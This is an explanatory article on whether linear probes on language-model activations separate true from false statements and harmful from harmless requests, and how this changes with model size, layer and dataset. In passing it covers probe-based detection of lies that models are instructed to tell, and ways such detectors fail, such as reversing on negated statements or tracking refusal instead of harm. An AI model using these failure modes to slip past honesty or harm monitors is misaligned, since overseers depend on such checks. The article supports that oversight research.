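# How the linear separability of truth and harm in language models changes with model size

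## What does it mean for a model to represent truth or harm linearly?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that simple classifiers, given only these numbers, can often tell true statements from false ones and harmful requests from harmless ones. Several groups report that the classifiers do this better in larger models, meaning those with more parameters, the values that are adjusted during training.

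The classifiers are linear, meaning that each one multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. When a rule this simple is enough, researchers say that the model represents truth (or harm) linearly. But the phrase covers several measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them, so a later token's vector comes to carry information about the text before it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 entries, so we can think of it as a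 point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A ten-token input to a thirty-layer model produces 300 activation vectors, so researchers have to choose which to read. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) read the last token of each statement at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the layer where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They chose that token because of an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*, where Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped activations between a true and a false version of the same prompt and found that swaps at the end of the statement shifted the model's true-or-false output.

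A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. Points with the same score form a flat surface at right angles to w, so a threshold on the score divides the space in two with a flat boundary. Linear separability is how well such a boundary separates two classes. If true statements score higher than false ones along w, then w is a truth direction.

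Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers because training a probe doesn't change the network. They pointed out that no layer can hold more information about an image than the raw pixels, since each layer computes only from the one below it, but a layer can put that information in a form that a linear probe can use. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of images wrong, while a probe on a late layer got 31% wrong. A linear probe therefore measures whether a weighted sum can pick up a distinction, which is a stronger condition than the distinction being present at all. A probe's success still doesn't prove that the network learned anything. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for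 handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe error rate from 8% to 2%.

Logistic regression sets the weights so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible. A difference-in-means probe (Marks and Tegmark call it a mass-mean probe) instead sets w to the vector from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. Either way, a probe on a single activation has one weight per entry, which comes to 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A flat boundary in 3,584 dimensions can split almost any 3,585 points according to any labels, even random ones. Success on the training examples may therefore be meaningless, so researchers score probes on examples that they held back.

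The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1. The probe orders three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the classes perfectly but in the wrong order, so reversing the sign of w would raise the AUROC to 1.

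AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so it needs no threshold. When a probe is applied to new data, its AUROC can stay high even if accuracy falls because the old threshold no longer fits. Bürger and colleagues observed that statements with and without a "not" need slightly different thresholds, so a probe with a single threshold can rank the statements of each kind well and still mislabel some of them.

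*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and the AI company Anthropic, instead reports probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC. This makes improvements near the top of the AUROC scale easier to see. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 looks small, but it halves the number of pairs that the probe gets wrong.

### What counts as truth, and what counts as harm

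In most of these experiments, truth means only whether a simple factual sentence is correct, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is labeled false. Marks and Tegmark do not consider whether an answer to a question is right, whether an expression of opinion is sincere, or whether a model is following instructions. For example, a model told to answer incorrectly is following instructions when it puts Paris in Egypt, even though the sentence is false. They use only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that such data cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what people commonly believe.

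Wu and Wei define truth in much the same way but control the wording more closely. Their examples are minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the words that determine the label. One pair places the same man in the United States Army in the true text and in the Marine Corps in the false one.

Honesty is different from truth. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a model reporting what it believes to be true, whether or not the belief is correct. Labeling a reply as honest therefore requires facts about the model as well as the world. In the dataset used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues for a stricter requirement, that a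 proper test of a lie detector must use models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. It reports that existing models trained for such tests often fail this requirement.

A probe that succeeds on a dataset of city names and countries has not been shown to detect honesty, because the dataset has no speaker who could be honest or dishonest. Truth and honesty are easy to confuse, though. In an appendix on what one might elicit from a superhuman model, Burns and colleagues describe "honesty" as the question of whether a given statement is true or false.

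A harm label usually records whether a request asks for something harmful, regardless of how the model answers. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the harmful request asks which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models also represent a request's harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse it. Activations at the end of the instruction cluster mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations over the tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. A harm detector built on the later activations may therefore be detecting refusal instead.

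Whether a request is harmful is also a different question from whether a model's behaviour is harmful. Burns and colleagues would want a superhuman system to judge whether an AI system's behaviour puts human lives or well-being at risk. A collection of user requests contains no examples of such behaviour, and a model could represent a request as harmful and still carry it out.

### Four quantities that come apart

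A claim that larger models represent truth "more linearly" could refer to separability within one dataset, transfer to other datasets, salience, or the number of labels a probe needs. All four can improve together, but an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others.

Separability within one dataset is the easiest kind to measure. A researcher trains a probe on some statements about cities, tests it on others, and records the AUROC. A high AUROC shows that something in the activations tracks the label on that dataset, which could be truth or anything else that correlates with truth in sentences of that form.

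Transfer is how well the same probe, with its weights unchanged, works on a dataset it wasn't trained on, such as statements about the meanings of Spanish words or the city statements with "not" added. This is a much harder test of whether the probe detects truth, because a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset may correlate with falsehood in another.

Salience is how much of the variation between activations a feature accounts for, relative to other features. Activations also differ in topic, grammar, the identity of the last word and so on, so truth can account for only a small part of the variation. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found a direction that separates true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, yet the two main directions that carry truth together account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Not all researchers use the term this way.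 Burns and colleagues propose the accuracy of a linear probe as one possible measure of salience; on a set of language tasks, their probes averaged 72%, against 82% when they retrained the whole model. That measure is close to separability, which Bürger's figures show can be high even when a feature's share of the variance is low.

Each model has an error floor, the lowest error a probe reaches when labels are plentiful. The number of labels needed to get near that floor can change even if the floor stays the same. For example, suppose each class scatters around its mean with standard deviation σ in every one of d dimensions, and the two means lie 3σ apart. A probe along the line between the means reaches an AUROC of 0.98 for any d. But a difference-in-means probe has to estimate that line, and every extra dimension adds noise to the estimate. With d = 4,096, it takes about 900 labelled examples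 of each class before the estimate is half signal and half noise, and AUROC at that point is about 0.93. Doubling d doubles the number of examples needed to reach the same AUROC.

Real activations do not scatter so evenly, so the calculation is only a guide. Larger models generally have longer activations, so by this calculation they would need more labels if nothing else about them changed. Wu and Wei found the reverse for true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 models. Using a probe that reads every layer and every token, they estimated that getting halfway from guessing to the floor takes 8,200 labels for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion.

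### A worked example

A toy model with two features is enough to show how a direction can separate true from false statements in one dataset but fail on another. The idea comes from Marks and Tegmark, who contrast truth with "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China go together. Each statement has a truth value t, which is +1 if true and −1 if false, and an association value a, which is +1 if its words go together and −1 if they do not. In a plain statement, a = t. For example, "Paris is in France" is true and its words go together. In a negated statement, a = −t, because "Paris is not in France" is false but its words still go together.

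Something like this association feature exists in real text statistics. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of statements about cities with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, assigns to them. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

Suppose the activation is a pair of numbers, (p·t, q·a), where p sets how strongly the model represents truth and q how strongly it represents association. True plain statements have activation (p, q) and false ones have (−p, −q), so a difference-in-means probe trained only on plain statements points along (p, q). It gives a plain statement the score (p² + q²)·t, which always has the right sign. A negated statement has activation (p·t, −q·t), so its score is (p² − q²)·t, which has the right sign only if the model represents truth more strongly than association.

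| Statement | t | a | Score with p = 1, q = 2 | Score with p = 2, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +5 | +5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +3 | −3 |

With p = 1 and q = 2, the probe scores every false negated statement above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. With p = 2 and q = 1, it ranks them all correctly, for an AUROC of 1. In both models, a probe trained and tested on the same type of statement, plain or negated, has an AUROC of 1. The individual scores on plain statements are also identical in the two models, so testing on plain statements alone can't distinguish them.

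More labels of the same kind would not help either, because one true and one false plain statement already determine the direction in both models. Logistic regression would give the same direction, since the widest gap between (p, q) and (−p, −q) also runs along (p, q).

The two models differ in the salience of truth, meaning the share of variance it accounts for. Over an equal mix of plain and negated statements, that share is p²/(p² + q²), which is one fifth in the model whose probe fails and four fifths in the model whose probe succeeds. If truth becomes more salient relative to association as models grow, transfer improves with size while separability within each dataset does not change. Marks and Tegmark suggest something similar for the LLaMA-2 models.

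Even in the failing model, the truth axis alone separates all the true statements from the false ones. A probe trained only on plain statements doesn't find this direction, but adding negated statements to the training data moves the probe toward it. If a fraction r of the training data is negated, equally in both classes, the probe points along (p, (1 − 2r)·q). With p = 1 and q = 2, it scores negated statements correctly once r exceeds 3/8. At r = 1/2, the association term is zero and the probe points along the truth axis. A better training set can therefore correct the same errors as a better model, so a comparison between model sizes has to hold the training data fixed.

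Bürger and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form to real activations. They approximate each activation as the average for its topic, plus *t* times a general truth direction, plus *a* times a second direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. In LLaMA3-8B, scores along this second direction have an AUROC close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones, much like the association axis in the example.

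### From model size to imperfect labels

So far we have assumed correct labels, which is reasonable for easy facts. But people who supervise a system more capable than themselves will sometimes label its outputs wrongly. Labels from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained are called weak labels. Burns and colleagues studied them by training large models on labels from small ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman systems. They are hopeful because the supervisor would only have to elicit a concept of truth or danger that the strong model already has, rather than teach it one.

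They say explicitly that this is a bet. One assumption they list is that a superhuman model will have a concept such as honesty, in a form natural enough to the model that eliciting it is feasible. They add that the problem might become much simpler if a linear probe could approximately recover the best solution. Reports that probes work better in larger models seem relevant to that possibility.

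As language models grow, linear probes separate true from false and harmful from harmless more cleanly, and they transfer better to new datasets. A concept that separates this cleanly in the activations should take few labels to identify, even if some are wrong. It will therefore be easier to use imperfect human labels to elicit honesty and harmlessness from models far more capable than today's.

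## What did the first comparisons across model sizes find about truth?

The claim that truth probes transfer better in larger models goes back to the revised version of Marks and Tegmark's paper, presented at the COLM conference in 2024. It compares LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). The first version, from 2023, did not compare sizes. It covered LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, two Meta models with about 13 billion parameters each.

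### Probing for truth without labels

Other researchers had already trained probes for truth. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). (Collin Burns was later the first author of the weak-to-strong study as well.) CCS starts from contrast pairs, which are two copies of the same question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A linear probe reads the activation for each copy and gives a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Exactly one of the answers is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

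(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would get no penalty from this term, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 per pair for that probe and is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0.

This formula doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that differs between the two copies could satisfy it. The most obvious is whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", and CCS removes that difference before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most salient feature is the model's knowledge, which may not be true. CCS therefore depends on the salience of truth much more than a probe with labels does. If truth becomes more salient as models grow, finding it with few or no labels should become possible.

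The 2022 experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of size, though, and their models also differed in architecture. Marks and Tegmark describe the field in 2023 as murky. CCS probes often failed to generalize, especially in autoregressive transformers, which generate text one token at a time. Levinstein and Herrmann had also found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which used labels, unlike CCS, failed on statements containing "not".

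### The datasets

Messy data may have caused these failures. If a model misreads a statement or doesn't know the answer, a probe on its activations will do badly no matter how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements they expected the models to understand and removed as many accidental clues as they could.

The main dataset has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", with one true and one false statement for each city. Each city has more than 500,000 inhabitants and a name that no other city on the list shares. Each false statement names a country drawn at random, with a probability equal to that country's share of the true statements. Without this weighting, a probe could have done well by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

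Another dataset has 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous words by hand. Two more datasets, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than", cover every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. With 45 numbers, each dataset has 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements.

Two of the remaining curated datasets add "not" to the city and translation statements, and two others join a pair of city statements with "both … and" or "either … or". In the "both" dataset, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. Marks and Tegmark also borrowed three datasets from other researchers as harder tests, because these were more varied and less tidy. One of them includes the claim "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true.

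They also had to rule out that the probes were detecting probable text rather than true text. True statements about cities are usually more probable than false ones, but the negated statements help separate truth from probability because they reverse this relationship. The reversal is stronger for negated translations than for negated cities, and Marks reports a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability for the negated translations in LLaMA-2-70B. The number comparisons also help because truth and probability are roughly uncorrelated in them. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

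As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", made up of 10,000 passages of nonfactual text. Each passage ends in the token to which LLaMA-13B assigns either the highest probability or the 100th highest. A probe trained to tell these endings apart learns to separate text by probability rather than truth. In LLaMA-13B, such probes beat guessing on some of the true/false datasets but generally did poorly, especially on negated statements and number comparisons. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they must have learned to detect something besides probability.

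### Where in the model to look

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide which activations to probe. They gave LLaMA-13B a prompt with a few translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one, "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'". The model should continue with FALSE. They ran a second prompt in which "one" replaced "floor", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from this run into the first, one at a time. If copying an activation pushes the model from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carries information that the model uses to label the statement.

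Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first group lies over the word that changed and probably encodes only that word. The last group lies at the end of the prompt. Converting its activations directly into words gives "true" and "TRUE", which shows that it encodes the model's answer. The middle group lies over the tokens that end the statement, in layers 7 to 13. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the model computes whether the statement is true and stores the result there. They took their activations from the last of these layers, over the final full stop.

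The two smaller LLaMA-2 models also store information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation, but LLaMA-2-70B does so for the city statements and not for the translations. The full stop may therefore be the wrong position to probe for some statements in the largest model. Probing there would tend to make the 70B model's probes look worse, so it can't easily explain why they did better.

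### Pictures at three sizes

The clearest evidence about size comes from plots of the activations. Marks and Tegmark reduced each LLaMA-13B activation from 5,120 entries to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. PCA doesn't use the labels, so if the true and false statements still form separate clusters, truth must be one of the most salient features of that dataset. The statements separated this way in most of the curated datasets. After Marks and Tegmark removed the top few PCA directions from LLaMA-13B's activations, a linear probe recovered almost no information about truth from the remaining ones.

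Truth stands out partly because the statements differ in little else. Marks and Tegmark limited the number comparisons to fifty-one and above because the sizes of the numbers would otherwise have dominated the pictures. Statements in a borrowed dataset about companies form three clusters, one for each sentence template. The pictures can show that truth is more salient in one model than in another on the same statements, but not how salient it is in ordinary text.

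When "larger than" and "smaller than" statements appear together, the activations of the 7B LLaMA-2 model cluster by surface features, such as which words appear in the statement. In the 13B model, true statements separate from false ones within each type, but the direction from false to true in one type is opposite to that in the other. In the 70B model, true statements separate from false ones along the same direction for both types.

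We would expect the 13B pattern from a model that mainly represents whether the first number is greater than the second. Like association in the Paris example, that feature matches truth in one kind of statement and is the opposite of truth in the other. To separate true from false statements of both kinds along a single direction, the model has to combine the numbers with the word that compares them.

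Marks and Tegmark found something similar inside a single model, LLaMA-2-13B, when they compared plain and negated statements about cities at different layers. In the early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements is opposite to the one for negated statements. In later layers the two directions become perpendicular, and eventually they align. This could mean that the model first computes whether a city and a country are closely associated, and only later whether the statement is true.

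The change across layers makes a progression towards abstraction more plausible, but it also complicates the comparison between model sizes. If a model's directions align only after a certain layer, the result depends on which layer we examine. A small model and a large one could differ in how early the directions align as well as in whether they align at all.

### Mass-mean probes and transfer

To measure how well a truth direction works on new statements, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on some datasets and tested them on others. They used logistic regression, CCS and the mass-mean probe, whose direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

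The probability that a mass-mean probe assigns to "true" is σ(θ·x), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, the probe uses a corrected version, σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the activations are noisy. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same Σ, the corrected direction is provably the one that logistic regression finds on average.

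The corrected version can do worse than the plain mass-mean probe on a new dataset where the noise is correlated differently, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose true statements are centred on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0), and within each class both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it helps to predict the noise in the first, so logistic regression subtracts some of it, which gives the direction (1, −0.8). The plain mass-mean direction is (1, 0). On this data, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.99 and the plain mass-mean probe has 0.92. If the correlation is −0.8 in a new dataset, subtracting the second entry adds noise, and the AUROC of the logistic regression probe falls to 0.80, while the mass-mean probe stays at 0.92.

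In LLaMA-13B, mass-mean probes transferred only slightly better on average than the other two methods, and all three did well on some very different datasets. With any of the methods, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine classified more than 92% of the Spanish translations correctly, though the two datasets seem to have little in common except that their statements are true or false. But probes trained on plain city statements transferred poorly to negated ones, and probes trained on "larger than" transferred poorly to "smaller than". Adding the opposite statements to the training data generally helped.

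To compare model sizes, Marks and Tegmark trained ten probes on each LLaMA-2 model. They used logistic regression and mass-mean probes on four training sets: cities, cities with their negations, "larger than", and "larger than" combined with "smaller than". They trained CCS only on the two sets that contain opposites. They tested each probe on eleven datasets, from the plain city statements to the borrowed collections. Marks summarized the result by saying that truth probes seem to generalize better in larger models.

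In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks found that probes generally transferred better between datasets that require recalling facts, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and the number comparisons. The "either … or" statements never fitted well with the other datasets, and Marks didn't know why. Adding negated statements to the training data helped with other negated statements but usually made transfer to plain ones a little worse. For example, a probe trained on plain city statements did better on plain translations than one trained on cities and their negations.

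These accuracies also depend on a step that a working truth detector could not apply to a single statement of an unfamiliar kind. Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average from its activations and set the threshold to zero, because many of their training sets did not determine a good threshold. Centring a new dataset this way requires a batch of statements from it, preferably with similar numbers of true and false ones.

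### Changing the model's answer

A probe can find a direction that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction, θ, and observed whether its answers changed. They used the translation prompt from the patching experiment, with one translation statement at a time on the last line. They added θ to the middle group of activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled θ so that adding it would change the probe's score for an average false statement to the score for an average true one.

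They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect. Let D be the probability that the model answers TRUE minus the probability that it answers FALSE. For false statements, the effect is

(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

where each D is an average. Suppose that D averages −0.5 for false statements and +0.5 for true ones, and that adding θ raises the false ones to +0.2. The normalized indirect effect is then 0.7. A value of 0 means that the intervention did nothing, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true as it does real true ones. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

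The 2023 version of the paper gives these values for the two 13B models:

| Training data and method | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
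| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| "Likely" text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "Likely" text, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The strongest intervention, with an effect of 1.41, moved LLaMA-13B from answering TRUE with an average probability of 77% to answering FALSE with 92%. The direction came from statements about cities but changed the model's answers about Spanish words, which is also a kind of transfer. Mass-mean directions had larger effects than logistic regression directions from the same data, even though the two methods classify statements about equally well. High separability therefore does not reliably show whether the model uses the direction a probe found.

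The "likely" control is less reassuring for interventions than it was for classification. The direction from probable text had almost no effect when it was found with logistic regression, but with the mass-mean method it scored 0.68 for false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction from true and false city statements scored 0.77, and CCS scored 0.49. Yet probes trained on probable text are bad at telling true statements from false ones. An intervention can therefore change a model's answer about truth even when its direction tracks truth poorly, so a large effect in this test is only moderate evidence of a truth direction.

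The revised paper adds interventions on LLaMA-2-70B, and one result doesn't fit the trend. Mass-mean probes trained on statements about cities and their negations performed poorly for the 70B model, although the same method and training data gave the largest effects in both 13B models.

### Competing explanations

Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for why different datasets can have different truth directions. A model might not represent truth, only features that match truth in some datasets, such as the size of a number. It might represent truth separately for each kind of statement, with one direction for plain statements and another for negated ones. Or it might represent truth in general alongside other features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another.

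They favour the last explanation, mainly because training on statements together with their opposites improved both transfer and the interventions. Better transfer to negated statements is weak evidence, since a probe trained on both kinds could have combined two separate directions. The intervention results are harder to explain that way, because adding negated city statements to the training data strengthened the mass-mean direction's effect on translations that contain no negation, where a separate direction for negated statements should not have helped.

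They extend this explanation to model size. In their account, small models represent surface features of the text, which may separate true from false statements in one narrow dataset but are unlikely to work elsewhere. Models of intermediate size represent concepts such as close association or accurate recall of facts, so a probe transfers to any dataset where the same concept separates true from false statements. Large models represent more abstract concepts, perhaps including truth itself, so probes trained on them transfer more widely.

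The pictures of number comparisons fit this account well but don't establish it, because a 70B model differs from a 7B model in many ways besides the abstractness of its concepts, and any of these might help a probe. Better transfer also doesn't show that the most general concept in the 70B model is truth rather than common belief, because testing on these statements can't distinguish the two.

The evidence is also narrow because it comes from three models in one family, which give only two steps in size. An accident of training in one of them could change the pattern. Even models of the same size can differ noticeably, as the two 13B models did in the interventions. Three models are also too few to fit a reliable curve of how fast probes improve with size. Later researchers have also questioned how general truth directions are. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Probing the Geometry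 of Truth* whether all language models have consistent ones, and Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue, in the words of their title, that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

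## Does one truth direction serve across different kinds of statement and task?

Much of the doubt about a general truth direction goes back to a test on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, using only statements without negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tried the same kind of classifier on negated versions, and its accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that matches truth in its training data but not outside it.

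That conclusion is about the classifier and doesn't settle what the language model represents. The model might have no general representation of truth, or it might have one that can't be identified from affirmative statements alone. Bürger and colleagues argue that the problem was the choice of training statements.

### A direction that flips with negation

Bürger and colleagues took six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and paired each set of affirmative statements with a negated set. They fitted two truth directions to the activations for these statements. The general direction, g, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the other, f, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

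The direction f has the same effect as association in the Paris example. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along g + f, so it ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than f and in reverse order if f is longer.

To check that the general direction, g, wasn't specific to the topics they had fitted it on, Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time and tested on it. g separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined with "and" or "or", none of which they had used to find it. A classifier built on the two directions detected lies that the model itself produced in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy.

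Most of these results come from LLaMA3-8B. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which suggests the structure is common. But those models differ in maker and generation as well as size, so we can't tell from them whether transfer improves as a model grows.

### The same model can pass or fail at different layers

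Bürger and colleagues examined one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked both plain and negated statements correctly.

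Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance g and f explain at each layer. At layer 7, f explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 g explained more than f. These figures match the probes' failure on negation in the early layers and their success in the middle ones. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing, not a fixed property of how the model represents truth. A probe that fails on negation may therefore have been trained on too early a layer.

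### Negation in more capable models

Bao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about each of the same six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They used four kinds of probe, three of them linear, and counted transfer as successful on a topic if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model (base and chat or instruct versions) | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
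|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 in both versions |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 in both versions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 in both versions |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 in the base version, 6 in the instruct version |

Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probe. In support, they note that the choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. They also ruled out that the probes were creating the direction by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, which reduced AUROC on statements about animals from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

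Transfer improved with size within both generations, from 7B to 13B in Llama 2 and from 8B to 70B in Llama 3.1. But Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Llama 2 13B, so size isn't the only factor. The threshold for success is very low, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 counts as successful but would be useless in practice.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem for this comparison. Bao and colleagues probed one layer per model, chosen the same way as in Bürger and colleagues' work. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found g and f about equally strong in the instruct version. Poulis and colleagues also report strong transfer between plain and negated city statements in all four of their models, including the smallest, Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters. So a model doesn't have to be large to have a truth direction that works for both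 plain and negated statements. Some of the improvement that Bao and colleagues found may reflect how early the direction settles in each model, and they didn't probe enough layers to separate this from the effect of size.

Bao and colleagues tested other kinds of text only on Llama-3.1-8B, so these tests can't show the effect of model size. Probes trained on single factual statements transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a trivia set. On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. When one was used to filter the model's own trivia answers, accuracy rose from 55% over all the answers to 64% over the 80% that the probe accepted, so about a fifth of the answers it rejected were correct.

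### Questions, counting and arithmetic

Azizian and colleagues reach a much more negative conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, ranging from trivia to biology to mathematical word problems. They used another language model to judge each answer, and trained a probe to predict that judgment from an activation at the end of the answer. Probes transferred among the datasets that mainly require recalling facts, but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the biology or mathematics ones.

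The probes also pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. When Azizian and colleagues made the probes use as few entries of the activation as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of those entries. They conclude that language models probably have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled.

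These probes had a different task from those discussed so far. Bürger and colleagues tested whether a model represents a given statement as true, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether the model's own answer was right. A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the right answer, so there may be no "false" for the probe to read. A probe could still detect wrong answers from signs of uncertainty, but these may differ considerably between a trivia answer and a worked calculation. So the results are strong evidence against a universal detector of mistakes, but weaker evidence against a general representation of truth in statements about facts the model has learned.

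Low cosine similarity also does not reliably mean poor transfer. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances 100 and 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. But almost all the variation is in the first entry, which both probes weight equally, so their scores have a correlation of 0.995 and they rank examples almost identically.

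In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for their datasets vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it explained 98%. This is not very surprising, because the weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Calculating it also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so we can't use it to predict whether a probe will work where we have no labels.

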